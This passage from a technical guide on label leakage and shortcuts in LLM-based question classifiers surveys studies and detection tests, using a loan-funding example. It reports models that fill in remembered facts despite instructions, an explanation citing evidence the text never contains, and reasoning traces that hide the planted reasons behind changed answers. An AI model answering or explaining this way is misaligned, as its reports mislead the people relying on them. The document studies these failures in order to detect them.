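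A wrong label had the opposite effect. In one case, the model was given "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?", with a prompt that labelled the two questions as unmatched. The model wrote that both asked for the same thing, but that some contexts might call for a more precise expression, so the questions did not fully match. Shi and colleagues describe such explanations as redundant, incoherent and containing errors of understanding. They give one example and don't report how often this happens, but it shows that a model can fit its explanation to the label it was given, even when that label is wrong.

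In a question-based classifier, two different labels could cause this. If the explainer sees a wrong answer to the question, such as YES for a narrative that names no purchase, it may invent a broader meaning of "purchase" to defend it. The prompt then contains a mistaken rule along with a mistaken example. If the explainer sees the target, it may account for the outcome instead of the answer:

> **Leaking:** "to expand her tailoring shop": NO. The request is too vague to attract lenders.
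>
> **Repaired:** "to expand her tailoring shop": NO. Expansion is an aim, and the phrase names nothing the loan would pay for.

The explainer should therefore never see the target, and it is better to withhold the answer at first too. The designer can ask for an explanation that ends in YES or NO and keep it only if that verdict matches the answer a person gave independently. A mismatch points to an example that is mislabelled or unclear.

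Shi and colleagues kept the label in the prompt but removed explanations whose final verdict disagreed with it. They also had people rewrite about 50 explanations, in a set of 10,000, that worked backwards from the label and contained phrases such as "supports the given label". A search for such phrases misses explanations that work backwards without using them, such as the lily explanation.

### Texts that contain the outcome

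The input text can reveal the final label no matter how carefully the designer writes the prompt. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) found this in two widely used legal datasets, one with more than 66,000 cases from Indian courts and the other with 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task in both is to predict which sections or articles of law are relevant to a case from its description.

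Some of the case descriptions named their own correct labels. One Indian case had three correct labels, Sections 406, 498A and 324 of the penal code, and its description stated that the police had registered offences under Sections 498A and 324. Another description named all three of its labels. A real description written before a court has considered the case would contain only facts. Pawar and colleagues noticed the problem while inspecting random cases, so they don't report how common it is.

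To prevent the leak, Pawar and colleagues replaced every number in the descriptions with a fixed character. Masking only the section numbers would have kept more of the text, but lawyers write these numbers in many ways ("302/34", for example), and any rule for finding them would miss some. Masking all numbers also removes dates and sums of money, which they considered a small loss for this task. The scores don't show how much the leak helped, because it is unclear whether the earlier systems in their comparison had masked anything.

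The same remedy would ruin some of the loan questions. "Does the narrative name a price?" has no correct answer once the prices are gone. Numbers also aren't the only carrier, since a description can name an offence in words. For loans, the safer approach is to control when the text was saved:

> **Leaking:** Rosa asks for $400 to help her shop grow. Update: thanks to 16 lenders, she has bought a second-hand freezer.
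>
> **Repaired:** Rosa asks for $400 to help her shop grow.

The invented update changes the correct answer to the purchase question from NO to YES, and only funded loans can have an update like it. The formula misses this leak too, because the model answers the question correctly. A equals C, so the measured leakage is zero, even though C now depends on the outcome. The classifier would score well on old loans and lose that advantage on new ones, which have no updates yet.

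Removing the outcome from the text doesn't help if the model already learned it during training, as it might have for a famous founder or a well-known court case.

### Questions written from the test data

The final label can also influence the questions before the answering model reads anything. Butler and colleagues' question-writing prompt includes labelled texts and the classifier's errors, which is legitimate as long as those texts come from the training data. If they include the loans later used to test the classifier, the questions can fit the quirks of those loans. For example, the question writer might propose "Does the narrative mention goats?" because three expired loans in the test set happen to mention them.

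The final label can leak through the choice of questions, even when every answer is correct, and this inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose the label is funding, and a designer has 240 candidate questions unrelated to it. If the designer tests each one on the whole dataset at the usual 5% significance level, about 12 will seem to predict funding by chance. If the designer then keeps those 12 and measures accuracy on part of the same data, those questions will look useful again.

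Machine-learning researchers call this mistake feature selection on the whole dataset. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) describes a prominent 2017 study that predicted suicidal thoughts in young people. The study's model had no predictive power once other researchers corrected this error. The journal article had 254 citations by the time it was retracted.

The same applies to every other choice a designer makes by looking at outcomes, including the wording of a question, the examples and the answering model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares regressions on model-generated labels with the same regressions on ground-truth labels. One error it counts is a result that is statistically significant in both but has opposite signs. A designer who tries several wordings and keeps the one with the most pleasing relationship to funding can unintentionally produce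 this error.

To fix this, the designer sets the test loans aside first, writes and revises everything using the remaining loans, and then runs the finished classifier on the test loans once. For a forecast, the test loans should also be more recent than the others, so that the questions can't draw on events from after the period they are supposed to predict.

### Leakage through probabilities

All of these routes depend on something the designer could have left out. A well-known 2021 result shows that information about the target can also pass through a model that had no contact with it.

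Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a small neural network on images of handwritten digits to answer "is this a four?" and "is this a five?", without telling it which digits were odd or even. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. A second network then received the first network's two probabilities for each image and had to predict whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from two concepts that were useless for this task.

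The probabilities contained more information than the yes/no answers. A network's probability for "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. A nine may get a slightly higher probability than a zero because it looks more like a four, although both are clearly not fours. The second network could use these small differences to roughly identify the digit and so predict whether it was odd.

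Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated a version of this experiment and added artificial datasets made of clusters of points. They compared probabilities with plain yes/no answers. They also tried an average of yes/no answers over repeated runs, with a random part of the network switched off each time. The table shows accuracy on the target, where guessing would score about 50%:

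| Dataset | Probabilities | Yes/no answers | Average of repeated yes/no answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, with the relevant ones removed | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Clusters, concept unrelated to the target | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Clusters, doubt about the concept predicts the target | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

Converting the probabilities to yes or no removed the leak in the first two datasets. In the last dataset, however, a plain yes or no discarded the useful information, which was whether the concept was truly ambiguous. Averaging over repeated runs preserved most of that information without bringing back the leak.

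*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar contrast on photographs. The researchers shuffled the concept labels, so a model that relied on the meaning of its concepts would do no better than chance. A model with yes/no concepts stayed near chance, while one that passed on continuous values was almost as accurate as with the unshuffled labels.

### Should the combiner receive P(YES)?

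These were small networks trained on images, while an answering model is a large network that nobody trained on the loan questions. The mechanism should still carry over, because P(YES) also depends on the whole text. Suppose two narratives name no purchase and both get a NO. One is warm and detailed, with a P(YES) of 0.15, and the other is curt, with a P(YES) of 0.02. If lenders prefer warm narratives, a combiner that receives the probabilities can learn to treat 0.15 as a good sign, so its weight on the purchase question partly measures warmth.

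This also happens with very confident models. Many of their probabilities are above 0.999 or below 0.001, but a combiner that receives log-probabilities can still distinguish 0.001 from 0.00001. Rounding removes most of these differences.

Repeated sampling doesn't help either, although it resembles the averaging by Lockhart and colleagues. If a designer asks the same question 100 times with random sampling, the share of YES answers is an estimate of P(YES) and contains the same extra information. Taking the model's most likely answer under several rewordings is closer to their method, but no one has tested whether it stops the leak in a language model.

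Yes/no answers are safer but not perfectly safe. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the images. Thirty yes/no answers can form more than a billion different rows, so a combiner may recognise kinds of narrative from the pattern of answers even if no single question matters. This doesn't count as leakage under the formula if the answers are correct, but it makes good predictions weak evidence that the questions measure what their names suggest.

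Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage isn't always bad. The list of concepts is usually incomplete, so a model that passes on nothing else can't predict well, and some leakage makes up for what is missing. A common objection is that leakage makes corrections unreliable, because a person who changes a wrong answer to the right one may also erase the extra information and make the prediction worse. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model can keep the accuracy it gains from leakage and still respond reliably to corrections if its training also rewards accurate predictions from fully corrected concepts.

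The argument is strongest where people must label every concept by hand or can't put the missing ones into words. The designer of a question-based classifier can often add the missing question with one more call per narrative. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if probabilities predict the target much better than yes/no answers do, the list of concepts probably needs work. For the loan task, that might mean adding a question about tone and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

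A platform that only wants to rank loans by their risk of expiring can reasonably give the combiner P(YES). If it also plans to tell borrowers which answers led to the prediction, it should give the combiner only the YES and NO answers, but it can still use the probabilities to choose which narratives a person reviews.

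## What shortcuts does the model take when the target is hidden?

A model takes a shortcut when it reaches an answer without using the evidence the question asks about. This can happen even when the prompt contains no hint about the target. If a text is about a well-known person or company, the model may answer from its training data, which may even include the outcome. With an unfamiliar text, it can still infer what the questions are for and base its answers on that.

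The model is less likely to answer from memory in the Kiva loan task than in the founder task that Griffin and colleagues studied, because few Kiva borrowers are famous, while some of the founders have long Wikipedia articles.

### Filling gaps from memory

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested when models answer from memory instead of from the text. For each of 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia articles, they wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. They repeated each text with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and an unrelated synthetic name matched on region and gender. The rest of the text stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the answers had to come from the name.

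Three commercial models read texts about people with famous names and labelled each person's occupation, age bracket, country of residence and gender. Some texts contradicted the famous person's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others left out all the relevant facts and mentioned only something like a community choir. The prompt told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to choose "cannot determine" if that wasn't enough. In a separate test, the models recognised 93% to 99% of the famous names.

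When the text contradicted what a model remembered, no model ever gave the remembered answer. When the text contained no evidence, one of the three models used its memory. The table shows how much more often each model gave the remembered answer for the famous name than for the synthetic one, in percentage points:

| Model | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
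| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |

Sharing only a first name or surname with a famous person had no effect on Luna's answers, and the names with a single edit produced remembered answers about 1% of the time. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people with steady attention on Wikipedia, but only 7.3 points for those whose page views came from a single spike.

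For gender, all three models sometimes used a different shortcut and inferred it from the first name. Across famous and control names, Gemini did this in about 7% of the texts without evidence of gender, Claude in 14% and Luna in 32%.

The zeros for Claude and Gemini don't show that these models always abstain when they should. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked models which of several legal holdings (courts' rulings on points of law) an opinion was citing. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a holding in 38% of those items, and the other five generative models did so in 62% to 86%. The results may differ because a similar holding looks like a plausible answer, while a vegetable garden doesn't point to any occupation.

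### True answers and supported answers

One of the texts said only that Sheryl Crow "likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden." Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment. That is true of the singer, but nothing in the text supports it. Wang and Song separate these two properties of an answer:

| | True of the famous person | Not true of the famous person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The text supports it** | A valid label that also matches the outside facts | A valid label, although the text is wrong or describes someone else |
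| **The text doesn't support it** | A memory shortcut | A fabrication |

Luna gave famous names 359 labels that the text did not support, and 354 of those labels (98.6%) were true of the famous person. A designer who checked them against an encyclopedia would conclude that the model was almost perfect. Human checkers who recognise the name can miss the problem too, because they may fill in the same fact.

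The person preparing the hand-answered sample should therefore record only what each profile supports. If a founder's profile doesn't mention management experience, the correct answer to "Does the profile mention management experience?" is NO, even if everyone knows that the founder once ran a large company. The leakage formula needs the same definition of a correct answer, or it will count answers based on the model's remembered facts as correct and miss the leak.

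### Instructions that make the shortcut more common

Wang and Song also added single sentences to the prompt and measured how the gap between famous and synthetic names changed. These are Luna's results for occupation when the text had no evidence:

| Added sentence | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.0 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 |
| Experts will check the labels, and inaccurate annotators will be removed | 25.7 |
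| Each specific label earns a bonus, but "cannot determine" doesn't | 29.3 |

The bonus directly rewards guessing, so its 12.4-point effect isn't surprising. The threat is easier to write by accident because it looks like a request for careful work. It still raised the gap by 8.7 points, perhaps because the model took "accuracy" to mean being right about the real person. None of the sentences led the models to contradict the text more than 0.1% of the time.

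For the founder task, "Be as accurate as possible" could have a similar effect. Wang and Song recommend defining accuracy as agreement with the text, so a safer instruction might be "An answer is correct only if the profile supports it", although they didn't test that wording.

### Ratings can change when factual answers don't

In another part of the study, the models read notes about job applicants and rated each applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, "based only on the note". Some notes listed only hobbies. Giving these applicants famous names raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from a baseline of 1.08, and the effect held up in a set of names the researchers had reserved for confirmation. Luna's average rating rose by 0.22 points from 4.70, but that result did not hold up. Claude gave almost every applicant a 5, with or without a famous name.

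Gemini never filled in a missing occupation, age or country, but the famous name changed its rating. One likely reason is that the rating scale had no "cannot determine" option. A designer who tests a model only on factual questions could therefore miss a shortcut that affects questions of degree, such as "Does this founder seem able to lead a large company?"

Luna's ratings changed when a note mentioned that the applicant had once met a famous person at an airport. The average rose by 0.19 points when the note otherwise contained only hobbies, and fell by 0.25 when the note was detailed.

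### Two safeguards and what they cost

Wang and Song tested a reminder that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. They also tested name masking, which replaced the name with "[PERSON]". With either one, Luna no longer gave unsupported answers from memory about occupation, age or country, and its accuracy on these three questions stayed at 99% or above when the text contained the facts.

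The reminder lowered Luna's accuracy at recognising gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, even though the texts in this test indicated gender through pronouns. This was partly because Luna answered "cannot determine" more often. Masking raised accuracy on the same question to 100% for all three models, but it requires software to find every name, and a classifier can't use it if its questions depend on who the person is.

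The reminder also wouldn't work for the founder task, because the person in the profile really is the famous founder. The designer would have to mask the name or use a different instruction from the one in the study, telling the model to ignore what it knows.

The texts were short and artificial, and they described some of the most famous people in the world, so the 17-point effect isn't necessarily typical. Longer texts usually contain answers to more of the questions, and most people in a dataset are less famous. But the study shows that a model can follow the text whenever the text contains evidence and still add outside facts when it doesn't.

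### Remembering the outcome

Designers usually develop a classifier on past cases, and the model's training data may include their outcomes. Researchers in finance call this look-ahead bias. With this bias, part of a model's apparent success at predicting an event from an earlier text comes from later information about the event in its training data.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured how much Llama 3.3 70B remembered by giving it only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. The model had to say whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown". Their measure, called lookahead propensity, is the total probability of the two answers that claim to know:

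`LAP = P(up) + P(down)`

In July 2020, Kodak announced that it would receive a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a researcher asks the model whether the original headline about the loan is good news, it could answer "yes" because of the headline or because it remembers that the shares rose.

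To separate the two, Gao and colleagues tested whether the model's reading of a headline predicted returns better when LAP was high:

`return = b₀ + b₁ × reading + b₂ × LAP + b₃ × (reading × LAP)`

A positive b₃ suggests that memory is contributing. On dates covered by the model's training, a reading one step more positive was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened this relationship by 0.067 percentage points, or about 32%. When the model forecast companies' capital spending from earnings calls, the same increase in LAP strengthened the relationship by about 12%. On dates after the training cutoff, LAP was close to zero and neither effect was statistically significant.

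*DatedGPT* (2026) tested the same problem with twelve small models, each trained only on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. On 61,000 sets of headlines, each about one company on one day, models whose training covered the outcomes had an advantage of 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per standard deviation.

Not every study finds that hindsight helps. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had current models and one trained before 2020 rate the same texts about healthcare companies. If hindsight helped the current models, their lead over the older one should have been larger on dates before their training cutoffs than on later dates. For one-month and three-month returns, the lead was negligible before the cutoffs and didn't shrink afterwards; the twelve-month results were inconclusive. Memory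 may matter less here because few healthcare companies get as much press coverage as Kodak did.

Court cases carry a similar risk. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of UK employment tribunals, warns that the training data may include published decisions and later commentary on them.

The finance studies mostly asked for a forecast or an overall reading. If the text contains the answer, a narrow question should make the model less likely to rely on memory. The answer to "Does the headline mention a government loan?" doesn't depend on what happened to Kodak's shares, but asking "Is this loan likely to transform the company?" can lead the model to use what it remembers.

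### Why recognition can leak the label

Recognising a person can reveal the outcome even if the model doesn't remember it, because successful people are easier to recognise. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 9,000 anonymised founder profiles and tested how often models could identify the founders. In small side experiments, models were about a third as likely to identify unsuccessful founders as successful ones.

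Suppose 1,000 successful and 1,000 unsuccessful founders have profiles that don't mention management experience. A model in the study, without web access, identified 17.2% of successful founders before anonymisation, so the rate for unsuccessful ones would be about 5.7%. If the model has memorised some management experience for everyone it identifies and answers YES for them, the column gets 172 unsupported YES answers for successful founders and 57 for the others. Even if all 229 were true of the real people, the column would still reveal information about success that isn't in the profiles. As with the updates in loan narratives, this advantage would disappear on new cases.

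Models can also produce false memories. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested a model on finance and accounting papers that had not appeared before its training data ended. The model claimed to know the publication status of 7.4% of the papers that were later published and 10.4% of those that weren't. Like other errors, false memories leak the target only if they are more common for one outcome than the other.

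### Does masking hide who the text is about?

Removing a name often leaves enough detail to identify its owner. These studies used different models and tests, so the rows give a rough range and don't rank the methods:

| Text | What the researchers changed | How often a model identified the subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profiles of successful founders, no web search | Nothing | 17.2% |
| | Full anonymisation | 1.3% |
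| Profiles of successful founders, with web search | Nothing | 77.0% |
| | Full anonymisation | 15.1% |
| Earnings calls | Replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders | 66.9% |
| | Masked and, where necessary, paraphrased the text | 9.0% |
| Company news, with four companies to choose from | Removed names, dates and price moves | 62% to 74% |

The founder results come from *VCBench*, which anonymised its data by removing the names of people and companies, grouping rare industries together and replacing exact job dates with ranges of years. The earnings-call results come from *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

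The last row comes from *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026), which tested decision models on 400 masked descriptions of company news. The three wrong options were companies in the same sector, chosen to be similar in size and amount of news. Guessing from the amount of news alone would have scored 28%. The commercial models did far better, presumably because details such as a drug approval or the number of stores can point to one company. Laya, an open-weight model, scored only 32%.

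A model that recognises a company doesn't necessarily use what it knows about it. When Dehkordi and colleagues restored the names, the model that had recognised the most companies didn't forecast any better. Demir's results for court cases were similar. Given only a case's citation, the strongest models could pick the right holding about three-quarters of the time, compared with one in five by guessing. But hiding case names and citations in the full passages lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so the models could mostly answer from the passage. High recognition rates show that memory could affect the answers, but a designer still has to check whether it does.

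### What masking removes besides memory

Names and numbers also help a reader interpret a text. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a company announces 10,000 layoffs. This is a sign of trouble for a struggling retailer, but it may reflect careful management at a profitable technology company. With both the name and the number removed, the two announcements look the same.

Wu and colleagues measured this loss on earnings calls held after the model's training cutoff, so the model couldn't have memorized the outcomes. GPT-4o mini scored each company's risk of a credit-rating downgrade over the next year. With the original transcripts, a one-standard-deviation higher score went with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade. This fell to 4.7 points with placeholders and 4.9 with the stronger method. The original scores didn't predict downgrades any better on calls from before the cutoff,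 so there was little sign of look-ahead bias for masking to remove.

Asking narrower questions didn't prevent the loss. When the model scored ten credit-risk factors separately and quoted a passage to support each score, masking still made the combined score less predictive. About 41% of the loss came from cases where the model lost its evidence or chose a different passage, and the rest came from reading the same passage differently.

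For the loan task, masking borrowers' names should have almost no effect on the answers, because whether a narrative mentions a freezer doesn't depend on who wrote it. Names and figures matter more for questions of degree, such as "Is the borrower's plan realistic?" A designer who needs to mask the text for these questions can at least keep the numbers that the answer depends on.

Dates can also prompt a model to recall what happened. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for AI trading agents, uses four versions of the same data: one with the real company and date, one with the company hidden, one with the date hidden, and one with both hidden. Comparing results across the versions helps separate memory of a company from memory of a period. A model might not recognise a small restaurant but still know what happened to restaurants after March 2020.

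Telling the model to ignore later events would be simpler, but may not fully work. One prompt in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) does this with the words "do not use any knowledge about events after" a given date. A 2024 study by Sarkar and Vafa found that such instructions did not completely remove look-ahead bias when models assessed risks from earnings calls, according to *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025). That paper proposes exchanging names between texts instead of using placeholders. The new names should be unfamiliar, since the model's answers would also draw on what it remembers about a famous name.

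### Guessing what the questions are for

A model that has memorized nothing about a borrower might still infer the target. The best evidence for this is an analogy with multiple-choice tests. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. All the models chose the correct option far more often than chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on school science questions, where random guessing would score about 25%.

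In a sample of reasoning traces, the models sometimes tried to reconstruct the missing question. When they did, their reconstruction matched the original question's meaning in 83% of correct answers on the science questions and 77% on the college-level ones, compared with 9% and 13% of wrong answers. The models may have succeeded partly because they saw the benchmarks in training, which Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out.

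If a model can work out a question from four possible answers, it might also work out a target from 30 questions about loan requests. But the comparison is limited because the prompt told the models to use any strategy necessary, and the answer options were all written for one question, whereas a set of loan questions could fit several targets. A model answering the loan questions also doesn't need to guess the target, and a correct guess would do harm only if it changed the answers.

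As with hints in the prompt, a reasoning trace may not reveal any of these shortcuts. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted reasons in the traces of three open models and then asked the models to explain their changed answers. When the planted reason was extreme, more than 90% of the explanations didn't mention it. An explanation can also contain made-up evidence. Luna justified its label for the Sheryl Crow text by saying that she "is identified as an entertainer", but the text never identifies her as one.

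## How can leakage and shortcuts be detected?

A model's explanations often leave out the shortcuts it took, so a designer has to look for shortcuts in the answers. Most tests compare the model's answers with those of people who answered the same questions about the same narratives without knowing which loans were funded.

### Do the model's answers predict more than human answers?

If the model reads only the evidence, its answers shouldn't predict funding better than correct answers do. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* turns this idea into a test:

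1. Rank the questions by how strongly the human answers correlate with the target, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the target from the human answers to the weakest question, and another from the model's answers to it.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's. This is the gap.
4. Repeat with the two weakest questions, then the three weakest, until all k are included.

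The final score averages the positive gaps and divides by the most they could have been:

`LEAK = Σ max(gap, 0) / (k × Z)`

Here Z is 1 minus the average F1 from the human answers. A score of 0 means that the model's answers never predicted better, and 1 is the maximum. This is an invented example with three questions:

| Questions used | F1, human answers | F1, model's answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
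| Weakest one | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Weakest two | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| All three | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

Z is 0.75, so LEAK is 0.35 / (3 × 0.75), or 0.16. With all three questions, the model's answers predict funding slightly worse than the human answers do, so a designer who checked only that row would miss the problem. It is visible in the first row, where a question that hardly relates to funding predicts it better than it should.

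The study applied the test to image classifiers. One task was to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other attributes. A network trained on a vision-language model's yes/no answers about those attributes had a LEAK of 0.99, while one trained on human labels had 0.41. Both predicted gender with an F1 of 0.95, so F1 alone did not reveal the difference in leakage. On a bird-identification task, the LEAK values were only 0.02 and 0.10. These networks passed along continuous scores, which leak more easily than plain YES and NO answers.

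A positive gap can also mean that the human answers contain mistakes that the model avoided. To check, a second person can answer the narratives on which the model and the first person disagree, without seeing either answer. A gap of zero doesn't rule out a leak, because the model's ordinary errors can cancel out the leak's effect and a linear classifier misses some patterns. Running the test on a prompt that deliberately states the target can show whether the test is sensitive enough. If the answers shift towards the outcomes but the gap doesn't change, passing the test is only weak evidence that a prompt has no leak.

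### Questions unrelated to the target

The correct answers to a question unrelated to funding can't predict funding, so if the model's answers do, the information came from somewhere else. Mahinpei and colleagues used this approach in their digit experiment, with questions about fours and fives when neither digit appeared in the data.

Questions unrelated to the outcome are hard to find for loans. Even "Does the narrative mention the weather?" may be related, because farmers write about rain and lenders may favor farmers. A designer can guarantee independence by adding a fact at random. For example, a coin toss decides which narratives get the extra sentence "She visits her sister most weekends", and the question is "Does the narrative say that the borrower visits a relative every week?" The wording is deliberately ambiguous because if the answer were obvious, the model would not need to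 guess, and even a badly leaking prompt would pass the test.

After asking several such questions, the designer trains a classifier on some of the loans and measures how well it predicts whether the rest were funded. The designer then shuffles the outcomes and repeats the procedure many times to estimate the accuracy that luck alone would produce. If the real accuracy is higher than the accuracy in 95% of the shuffled runs, the answers probably leak.

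A model can fail this test without guessing the target. For example, it might miss the added sentence more often in long narratives, which might also be funded more often. A pass is evidence only about questions like those in the test, so "Is the borrower's plan realistic?" could still leak.

### Shuffled answers

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by retraining each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. Shuffling preserves how often each label occurs and which labels occur together, but the labels no longer describe their images, so accuracy above chance is a sign of leakage. On a task with 100 classes, a model with yes/no concepts scored 1.0%, which is chance, and one that passed on continuous values scored 65.3%.

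This test doesn't carry over directly to a prompted model. The model wasn't trained on the human answers, so shuffling them doesn't change the model's answers. Shuffling the model's own answers among all the narratives doesn't help either, because it destroys the legitimate evidence along with the leak, and every classifier's accuracy falls to chance. The original test applies only if the designer fine-tuned the answering model on human answers.

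A narrower shuffle does work, in which the designer shuffles the model's answers only among narratives with the same correct answer. This keeps the model's error rate but breaks any link between its errors and the outcomes. In the earlier example of 1,000 narratives, 400 named no purchase, and the model wrongly answered YES for 60 of them. Funded loans made up a quarter of the 400 but received 30 of the 60 wrong answers. A shuffle would give them about 15, and almost never 30.

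The same study used a second test that needs no retraining. The designer fits the combiner on the model's answers, then replaces those answers with the correct ones without changing the combiner's weights. More accurate answers should normally improve the predictions. In the study, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% for the model with yes/no concepts and fell sharply for the one with continuous values. A fall suggests that the combiner relied on something the correct answers don't contain. Accuracy can also fall because the model answers YES more often than people do, which makes the combiner's threshold wrong for human answers.

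### Changing one fact

The tests so far look for patterns across many narratives. A designer can also edit a single narrative and see which answers move. Take this invented one: "Rosa sells vegetables at the market. She asks for $400 to buy a second-hand freezer." The table shows the correct answers, with those that should change in bold:

| Version | Says what the money will buy? | Says how she earns a living? | Mentions an earlier loan repaid? |
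| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | YES | YES | NO |
| The purchase becomes "to help her business grow" | **NO** | YES | NO |
| Adds "She repaid her first loan last year" | YES | YES | **YES** |
| "Asks for" becomes "would be so grateful for" | YES | YES | NO |

If the purchase answer stays at YES in the second row, the model is using something other than the stated purchase. If the news about the repaid loan changes the purchase answer, a general impression of Rosa is probably affecting it. The last row tests whether tone affects the answer. A model can also change its answer at random, so the designer should send the original several times and count only changes that occur more often than they do across those repeats.

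The test needs both edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't, because a model that always answers YES will be stable when the tone changes even though it isn't reading the text. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have mattered, but changed after only 31.9% of those that should have. Extending a claim to a new domain changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, and removing a hedge such as "may" changed it 21.0% of the time. Models should do better on the loan questions, because replacing a freezer with a general aim is a plainer change than removing a hedge.

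Human reviewers should check the edits before the test. Three annotators reviewed the edits in that study, and for 42 of the 288 meant to change a claim, there was no majority agreement that the claim had changed in the intended direction. Some padding that looked harmless, such as "as is well known", also added a claim.

Swapping or masking a name is also a changed-fact test. The audit that reassigned definitions edited the prompt instead of the text. These tests find only the influences that someone thought to edit. If the model favours borrowers from one region, changing details about freezers and loan histories won't reveal it.

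### What do information-theoretic measures add?

For one question, a designer can calculate the conditional measure of leakage by counting cases, as in the earlier example. For 30 questions, there are far too many possible rows of answers to count. Makonnen and colleagues estimate the leakage with two classifiers instead. One predicts the target from the correct answers C, and the other from C together with the model's answers A:

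`leakage ≈ log loss(C) − log loss(A, C)`

Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true outcome. The designer measures it on loans that neither classifier was trained on. If adding A lowers the loss, the model's answers contain extra information about funding.

Unlike the gap test, this measure isn't lowered by the model's ordinary errors, and it can detect patterns that a linear classifier would miss, but it needs more data. Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets of 500 to 10,000 cases with 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage did, but a few from the smallest setting were negative, which is impossible for real leakage. The results also depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable.

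Counting has the opposite problem with small samples, because chance patterns look like a little information. For one yes/no question and two outcomes, a model with no leakage would show about 0.0014 bits on average with 1,000 narratives and 0.014 bits with 100. The 0.015-bit leak in the earlier example would therefore be noticeable with 1,000 narratives but hard to distinguish from chance with 100.

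Information measures can also look for a halo effect. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a score for each pair of questions, i and j:

`ICL = max(0, (I(A_i; A_j) − I(C_i; C_j)) / √(H(A_i) × H(A_j)))`

It is positive when two of the model's answers share more information with each other than the correct answers do.

A leakage score near zero can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four image models scored almost zero on both kinds of leakage because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label directly from the image. A combiner can't bypass the answers, since it never reads the text, but a model that answers NO to every question also has zero leakage. Designers should therefore report leakage together with the accuracy of the answers.

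### How leakage creates a difference that doesn't exist

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether funded borrowers mention a repaid loan more often than borrowers whose loans expired. In truth, 20% of the narratives in each group mention one. The model finds 90% of these mentions in both groups, but among narratives that don't mention one, it wrongly answers YES for 5% in the expired group and 15% in the funded group, perhaps because funded narratives sound more trustworthy.

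| | Expired loans | Funded loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narratives | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct answer is YES | 200 | 200 |
| Correct YES answers from the model | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong YES answers from the model | 40 | 120 |
| Observed share of YES | 22% | 30% |

The general formula, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives in a slightly different form, is:

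`observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-yes rate`

Sensitivity is the share of true YES cases that the model finds. The model answers correctly 90% of the time overall, yet the researcher sees an 8-point difference, about four times its standard error. A larger sample would make this false finding look more certain.

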